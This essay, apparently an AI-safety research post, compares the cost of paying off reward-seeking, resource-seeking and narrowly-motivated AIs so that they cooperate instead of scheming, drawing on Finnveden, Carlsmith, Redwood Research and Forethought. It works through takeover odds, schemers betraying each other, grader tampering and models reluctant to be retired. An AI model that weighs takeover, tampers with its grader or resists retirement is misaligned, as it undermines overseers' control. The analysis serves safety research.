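A reward-seeker seems easier to pay off than an AI that wants galaxies. A guaranteed score of 1 would be worth nothing to the AI that wants galaxies, so people would have to offer it a share of what they own or might one day own. But some goals about the outside world are small, and some reward-seekers may want reward without end, so it helps to compare four AIs. One wants a high score on its current task, and another wants high scores forever. A third wants as many resources as it can get, for paperclips or anything else. The last wants a tungsten cube to stay on a particular desk, and cares less about each year than about the one before.

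| | Reward this episode | Reward for ever | Ever more resources | A cube on a desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Almost nothing per task | Almost nothing per payment, but people give up the power to stop | A share of all resources, which rises with the AI's chance of taking over | A cube and some desk space |
| Speed of delivery | By the end of the task | Never complete | Mostly later, when people are richer | Starts today |
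| Ease of checking | Fairly easy if the AI trusts its score | Past payments only | Hard until the resources arrive | Needs a reliable view of the desk |
| Lasting guarantee | Until developers record the score | Permanent | Until the AI holds the resources, then secure ownership | Mainly the first ten years |
| Who can pay | Whoever controls the grader | Whoever controls the machines in each future year | Whoever ends up with a large share of resources | Whoever controls the desk |
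| Danger removed | Some, though it had little reason to take over | A great deal, if it believes the promise | A great deal, but only while its chance of winning is low | Some, though it had little to gain by taking over |

The table assumes that each AI wants only one thing, which the earlier cases of mixed motives suggest is too simple.

### Half of everything, discounted twice

Lukas Finnveden begins his analysis of resource-seeking AIs with a case that leaves little room for a deal. People form one group and AIs another, and each group values every extra unit of resources as much as the last. Whatever one group gains, the other loses, so no deal would benefit both, except perhaps one to avoid a disaster that would destroy them both.

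Real people have more room to bargain because limited resources can satisfy some of their wants. Finnveden notes that a tiny fraction of the universe's resources could give a trillion people good lives on Earth. People who cared mainly about that could give up a large share of the rest. Carlsmith likewise says that how much we give up by making such an offer depends on how quickly extra resources become less valuable to us.

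The AI still has to believe the offer. Finnveden imagines that people sincerely promise it half of all future resources. He guesses that they would keep the promise half the time, and that the AI would halve this again because it can't fully trust the evidence. The offer is then worth

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

or 12.5% of all resources. An AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity would rebel if its chance of success were higher than that. Finnveden rounds the figure down to about 10%.

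This offer would have people give up a lot to prevent a takeover that would probably fail. They would lose half of everything whenever they kept their word, or a quarter on average. In return, they would avoid a 10% chance of losing control and, by Finnveden's guess, about a 5% chance that most people die. He says he is hesitant to make such an offer.

We can find the price at other levels of capability. If c is the AI's credence that people will pay and p is its chance of a successful takeover, it will cooperate for a share x of all resources when

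x > p / c

If c is 0.25, as in Finnveden's example, an AI with a 20% chance of success would accept only an offer of more than 80% of everything. If its chance of success is above 25%, no offer is large enough.

An equally suspicious reward-seeker would also rebel if its chance of success were above about 25%, assuming success would make its reward completely secure. But up to that point, people could deter it with a payment of 0.99 on its reward scale, which would cost them nothing, whereas the resource-seeker would want the whole universe. The reward-seeker would probably also be less suspicious, since people save almost nothing by cheating it.

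The resource-seeker is much cheaper to pay off when it is weak. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on AIs with at most about a 1% chance of taking over. At Finnveden's level of distrust, an AI with a 1% chance would cost 4% of all resources, and one with a 1-in-100,000 chance would cost 0.004%. Redwood Research therefore thinks a deal is possible even if the AI always wants more, and considers it more important that the AI doesn't want people to do anything they find deeply abhorrent.

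Paying an AI in resources could also help it take over. Forethought points out that a misaligned AI that owned half the universe might soon be able to seize the other half. Small payments can be risky too. An AI might claim to want only some scientific simulations, then use the results to plan a takeover. A high score gives an AI nothing it could use to take over.

### When AIs want different things

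So far we have assumed that the resource-seekers act as one group. Finnveden is more optimistic about paying AIs that want resources for different purposes, because each has to worry about what the others would do after a takeover.

He imagines 20 AIs that each value only their own power. To see how this affects the price, suppose that together they have a 90% chance of taking over, after which they fight until one controls everything. If each is equally likely to win the fight, each expects

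0.9 / 20 = 0.045

or 4.5% of all resources. With a credence of 0.25, an AI would expose the plot for anything over 18%. People would only need to pay the first one to come forward. If the 20 shared a goal, they would expect 90% between them, and no offer could match that.

Copies of the same reward-seeking model are similarly divided if each cares only about its own episode, because one copy gains nothing from another's high score. Each copy is therefore willing to report the others, but developers also have to pay every copy separately.

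By contrast, one cube on one desk satisfies every copy that wants the cube. But if somebody takes it away, all the copies want it back, so they have a strong reason to work together.

Forethought discusses the same difference for AIs that want money. If every instance (a running copy of a model) cares as much about payments to the other instances as about payments to itself, developers can satisfy them all by paying one. If each cares only about its own money, developers must pay each one. Forethought recommends paying every instance, because developers may not know which kind they have and the sums it discusses are small.

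Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises the related problem that a deal made in one conversation may not bind the model's other instances. A deal with one instance of a selfish reward-seeker binds none of the others, but developers can offer the same deal again at the start of every task.

### Outside goals that cost little

An AI can care about the outside world and still want little of it. Finnveden considers AIs that would be mostly satisfied if people used a millionth of the universe's resources in a certain way. He expects many of them to get this without any promise. Suppose people held roughly equal shares of the resources. If one person in a thousand felt grateful to the AIs that had helped prevent a takeover, and gave them a thousandth of their own share, the AIs would have a millionth of the total.

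A formal promise would therefore make only a modest difference. Finnveden guesses that a strong one might raise such an AI's confidence in being paid by about 10 percentage points. It could help, for example, if the AI feared that the company would lose the AI's weights or never tell anyone what the AI had done.

He gets a similar result for an AI that values resources logarithmically, so that each tenfold increase is worth the same. He suggests measuring resources in human lifetimes and adding one, so that having nothing is worth zero:

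u = log₁₀(resources + 1)

Finnveden uses an estimate that the universe could support 10⁵⁴ lives. If a billion AIs shared a millionth of the universe, each would have enough for 10³⁹ lives, and u would be 39. If they shared a tenth, each would have enough for 10⁴⁴ lives, and u would be 44. Going from nothing to a millionth therefore raises u by 39, while going from a millionth to a tenth raises it by only 5.

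Even the entire universe would raise u only to 45. An AI guaranteed a millionth of the universe would already have 39/45 of the maximum u, so it would rebel only if its chance of success were above about 87%. Although it always wants more resources, it behaves much like a well-paid reward-seeker.

Forethought proposes that developers deliberately train AIs to be risk-averse about resources. The AI might still want paperclips, but it would prefer a likely small payment to a less likely fortune. Forethought's ideal is an AI that values its wealth w, in dollars, according to

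u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where α controls how quickly extra money loses its value. However rich the AI gets, u never rises above 1.

This explains the earlier price of $394 for an AI with a 50% chance of taking over and a 51% chance of being paid. Because limitless wealth is worth almost exactly 1, rebelling is worth 0.5, so the AI cooperates for a payment of x dollars when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−αx)) > 0.5, or x > ln(51) / α

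With α at 0.01, x is a little over $393. If the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, an ongoing payment of about 10 cents a day is worth as much to it as that lump sum. Under this formula, the price doesn't depend on how much money the AI already has.

It would still be affordable to pay an AI much less risk-averse than this one, which might seem absurdly timid. With α at 0.000001, the AI is almost indifferent between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001, as a person might be. Given the same choice about taking over, it would cooperate for about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Forethought expects a day of superintelligent work to be worth far more than that.

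An AI can also be too easily satisfied. Forethought describes one that could either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With α at 0.01 it cooperates, but if $10 were nearly all it wanted, it would steal. The same problem arises with a reward-seeker that can tamper with its grader. It may not want to take over the world for a score of 1, but it would rather overwrite the score with near certainty of success than rely on a promise it only half believed.

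Forethought is cautiously optimistic that training could produce enough risk aversion, because many different values of α would be suitable and developers can easily tell which gamble an AI should have chosen. If such training works, developers could cheaply pay an AI to cooperate even if its goal has nothing to do with reward.

### A data centre, a cube and a discount rate

People in a rich future could pay many AIs that want a millionth of the universe, even if the companies that built them had closed. Finnveden contrasts these AIs with ones that want their original data centre to stay undisturbed and keep logging high rewards for ever.

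If an AI wanted a new entry every second, the log would need about 3.2 billion entries in a century, which would fit on a memory stick. The building would cost more, because the company could no longer sell the site or replace the machines with better ones. Even so, this is a small price for a large company to pay for an AI's cooperation.

Only the laboratory can easily give this AI what it wants, though. If the laboratory demolishes the building, nobody else can make up for the loss, because a copy of the data centre somewhere else would not be the original. So Finnveden thinks a serious promise from the laboratory could do more to change this AI's mind than it would with an AI that anybody could pay.

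"Undisturbed" is also hard to define exactly. Disks wear out, and someone has to replace them. The AI might consider this necessary maintenance or an intrusion, and developers would need to find out which before promising anything.

The AI in the data centre case is a reward-seeker whose goal is also partly about the outside world, because it wants reward in a particular building. It resembles the AI that wants the tungsten cube, except that it cares about every future year equally.

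The commenter who proposed the cube asked why developers who want to give an AI a preference they can easily satisfy should choose a preference for reward. One advantage of the cube is that putting it on the desk doesn't affect training or deployment. Success is also easier to define, because developers wouldn't need to work out whether the AI wanted the score, the update or some other part of the training process.

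The cube is cheap to guarantee because of the discount. At 21% a year, the first ten years account for about 90% of the total value, and removing a 1% yearly risk adds very little. Even if a successful takeover made the cube completely safe, the AI would need better than a 96% chance of success to gain by trying.

If the AI discounted by only 0.1% a year and faced the same 1% risk, it would gain by attempting a takeover with a one in ten chance of success. These figures are the same whether the AI wants a cube on a desk or a 1 in a log. How easy an AI is to pay off therefore depends more on how far ahead it cares and how soon it has enough than on whether it wants reward. An AI that wants reward forever is much harder to pay off than one that wants a cube for the next few years.

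What an AI wants still affects how easily developers can pay it. Suppose one AI wants a high score from a grader and another wants an object kept on a desk. Developers control the grader more closely than the desk, which a cleaner might clear. The second AI would also need a way to see the desk, such as a camera, and would have to trust what the camera showed.

Some real models may have modest wants of this kind. Redwood Research mentions signs that some would prefer not to be retired, or would like to keep a public voice through a blog, which a company could easily host. Transformer reports anecdotes in which Claude, given free tokens (the units of text that a model produces), used them to draw fractals. A few fractals cost almost nothing, but an AI might want many. Giving it one free token for every hundred it produced for people would add about 1% to the cost of running it, and giving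 it one for every token would double that cost.

The commenter nevertheless guessed that reward would be the better choice, for two reasons unrelated to the cost of supplying it. Training will probably make AIs want reward anyway, so developers might do better to strengthen that desire than to add another. It is also probably easier to build an AI that intensely wants reward than one that intensely wants a cube on a desk.

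### The case for paying in reward

Developers can pay a short-sighted reward-seeker before the world changes so much that they can't keep their promise. A resource-seeker may have to wait until people are rich enough to pay it, and hope that the people who made the promise are still in charge.

Developers could also isolate a reward-seeker from the internet and still satisfy it completely by giving it a score of 1. An AI that wants something done in the outside world gains nothing from being treated well in isolation, or from having its weights stored, unless somebody else does that thing for it.

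This difference affects what an AI loses by confessing. Peter Salib, a law professor quoted by Transformer, points out that developers may retrain an AI that reveals its misalignment or decide not to deploy it, so it may lose its chance to work in the world. That would be a great loss for an AI that wanted to cure cancer or build better solar panels, but an AI that wants a high score on its current task loses nothing once it has been rewarded for confessing.

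High scores are also morally harmless. An AI with goals about the outside world might want something that is easy to provide but unacceptable, such as for people to torment a few animals, and developers would have to refuse.

Developers who pay in reward also don't have to search through everything an AI might want in the world. Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish's experiment with Claude 3 Opus shows how hard it can be to find the right payment. They let the model object to tasks it didn't want to do, and sometimes offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. According to Transformer, the model took the deal more than 75% of the time. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering it a chance to take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's model welfare work.

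The model may have cared more about being heard than about the donation, or it may have behaved as it thought a principled assistant should. Either way, the more expensive offer had no additional effect. Developers might have to work out whether a reward-seeker wants a score or an update, but they can produce both on their own machines.

### The case against

Carlsmith suggests that developers who don't know an AI's goals could offer it something useful for almost any goal, such as computing power or more freedom. Developers could also promise to work out later, with better tools, what the AI wanted, and reward it then. But an AI that only cares about reward on its current episode can't use the computing power after the episode ends, and the later reward would come too late. If developers misjudge which part of the training process such an AI wants, their offer may be worthless to it.

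Resources also have the advantage that people can finish delivering them. Once an AI owns money or a star system, it can look after its property, though it may still need laws or defences to keep others away. An AI that wants reward forever depends on people to keep providing it. To end this dependence, people would have to give the AI control of the machines that produce the reward. That might be acceptable if the machines were in one isolated building, but not if the AI also wanted control over everyone who could threaten the building.

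Because reward-seekers need so little to satisfy them, people other than their developer can bribe them too. A thief who broke into a company's computers could give a reward-seeker a perfect score, but couldn't plausibly promise a resource-seeker a tenth of the universe. A reward-seeker that isn't already getting the reward it wants is therefore easier to bribe than almost any other AI.

An AI whose wants are easy to satisfy could also be paid less than its contribution deserves. Finnveden considers a rule under which people pay each AI enough that it doesn't regret helping them. A ruthless AI that wanted paperclips would then earn far more than an AI that wanted staples but had scruples about harming people, because the AI with scruples would have helped for less. A reward-seeker would earn almost nothing. In the worst case, the rule would encourage AIs to make themselves greedier or more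 ruthless, though Finnveden thinks people could probably detect this later with better technology and refuse to pay for it.

### How much danger does the payment remove?

Perhaps the most serious objection to paying short-sighted reward-seekers is that they were less dangerous to begin with. Carlsmith says short-term rewards work best on an AI's short-term motivations, whereas a desire to take over usually involves longer-term aims as well. Finnveden agrees that AIs that mainly care about the near future pose less takeover risk, and so have less to offer in a trade.

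Carlsmith and Finnveden both still see some value in paying them. Carlsmith notes that much of the work people want from AIs requires only short-term goals, so an AI that does this work honestly could be very useful. Finnveden adds that an AI might have harmless short-term wants and a strong aversion to admitting them. If it admitted them in return for payment, developers would learn that their training had gone wrong, which could matter a great deal for the next model. Some AIs may also weigh near and distant rewards much as people do, and so prefer a good offer today to a chance of power later.

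The comparison also depends on how common each kind of AI will be. In its essay on fitness-seekers, Redwood Research argues that they are more likely to arise than classic schemers and easier to defend against, so measures aimed at them could do a lot of good for the effort involved. A payment that removes a small danger from many AIs may do more good than one that might remove a large danger from a few.

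Finnveden has tried to estimate the value of promises to AIs with long-term aims. He imagines that the leading company promises 10% of its equity as possible payments, and asks how much this would reduce the risk of takeover compared with what would have happened otherwise. His rough calculation is

15% × 50% × 17% × 20% × 55% ≈ 0.14%

The 15% is his guess at the chance that the promise changes a given AI's mind. He halves this because there may be several kinds of AI, and one of them might have cooperated anyway. If the promise persuades an AI, he thinks its help would lower the risk of takeover by about 17 percentage points. The 20% allows for the possibility that AIs have no hidden misaligned goals, and the 55% allows for the possibility that developers discover the problem without the promise. Multiplying these together gives a reduction of about 0.14 percentage points, from a starting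 risk he puts at around 20%. He warns against taking the numbers at face value.

Finnveden guesses that the promise has a 25% chance of changing the mind of an AI that always wants more resources and doesn't share its goals with other AIs. For the other kinds of schemer he considers, he uses an average of half that. On these guesses, an AI that always wants more is one of the more promising to bargain with, provided it expects its rivals to get most of the gains.

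This is consistent with reward being easy to provide. Finnveden's calculation concerns AIs already inclined to scheme, and an AI that only wants its next score would rarely be among them. Paying such an AI would mostly bring other benefits, such as fewer faked results and less risk that someone else buys its help.

Developers may not know which of these kinds of AI they have. They could offer a high score, a modest wage and a few small favours together, since none of these costs much, and see which ones change the AI's behaviour. An AI that wanted reward for ever would still want a guarantee of it even if it accepted all three, and one that wanted ever more resources would still compare the offer with its chance of taking over.
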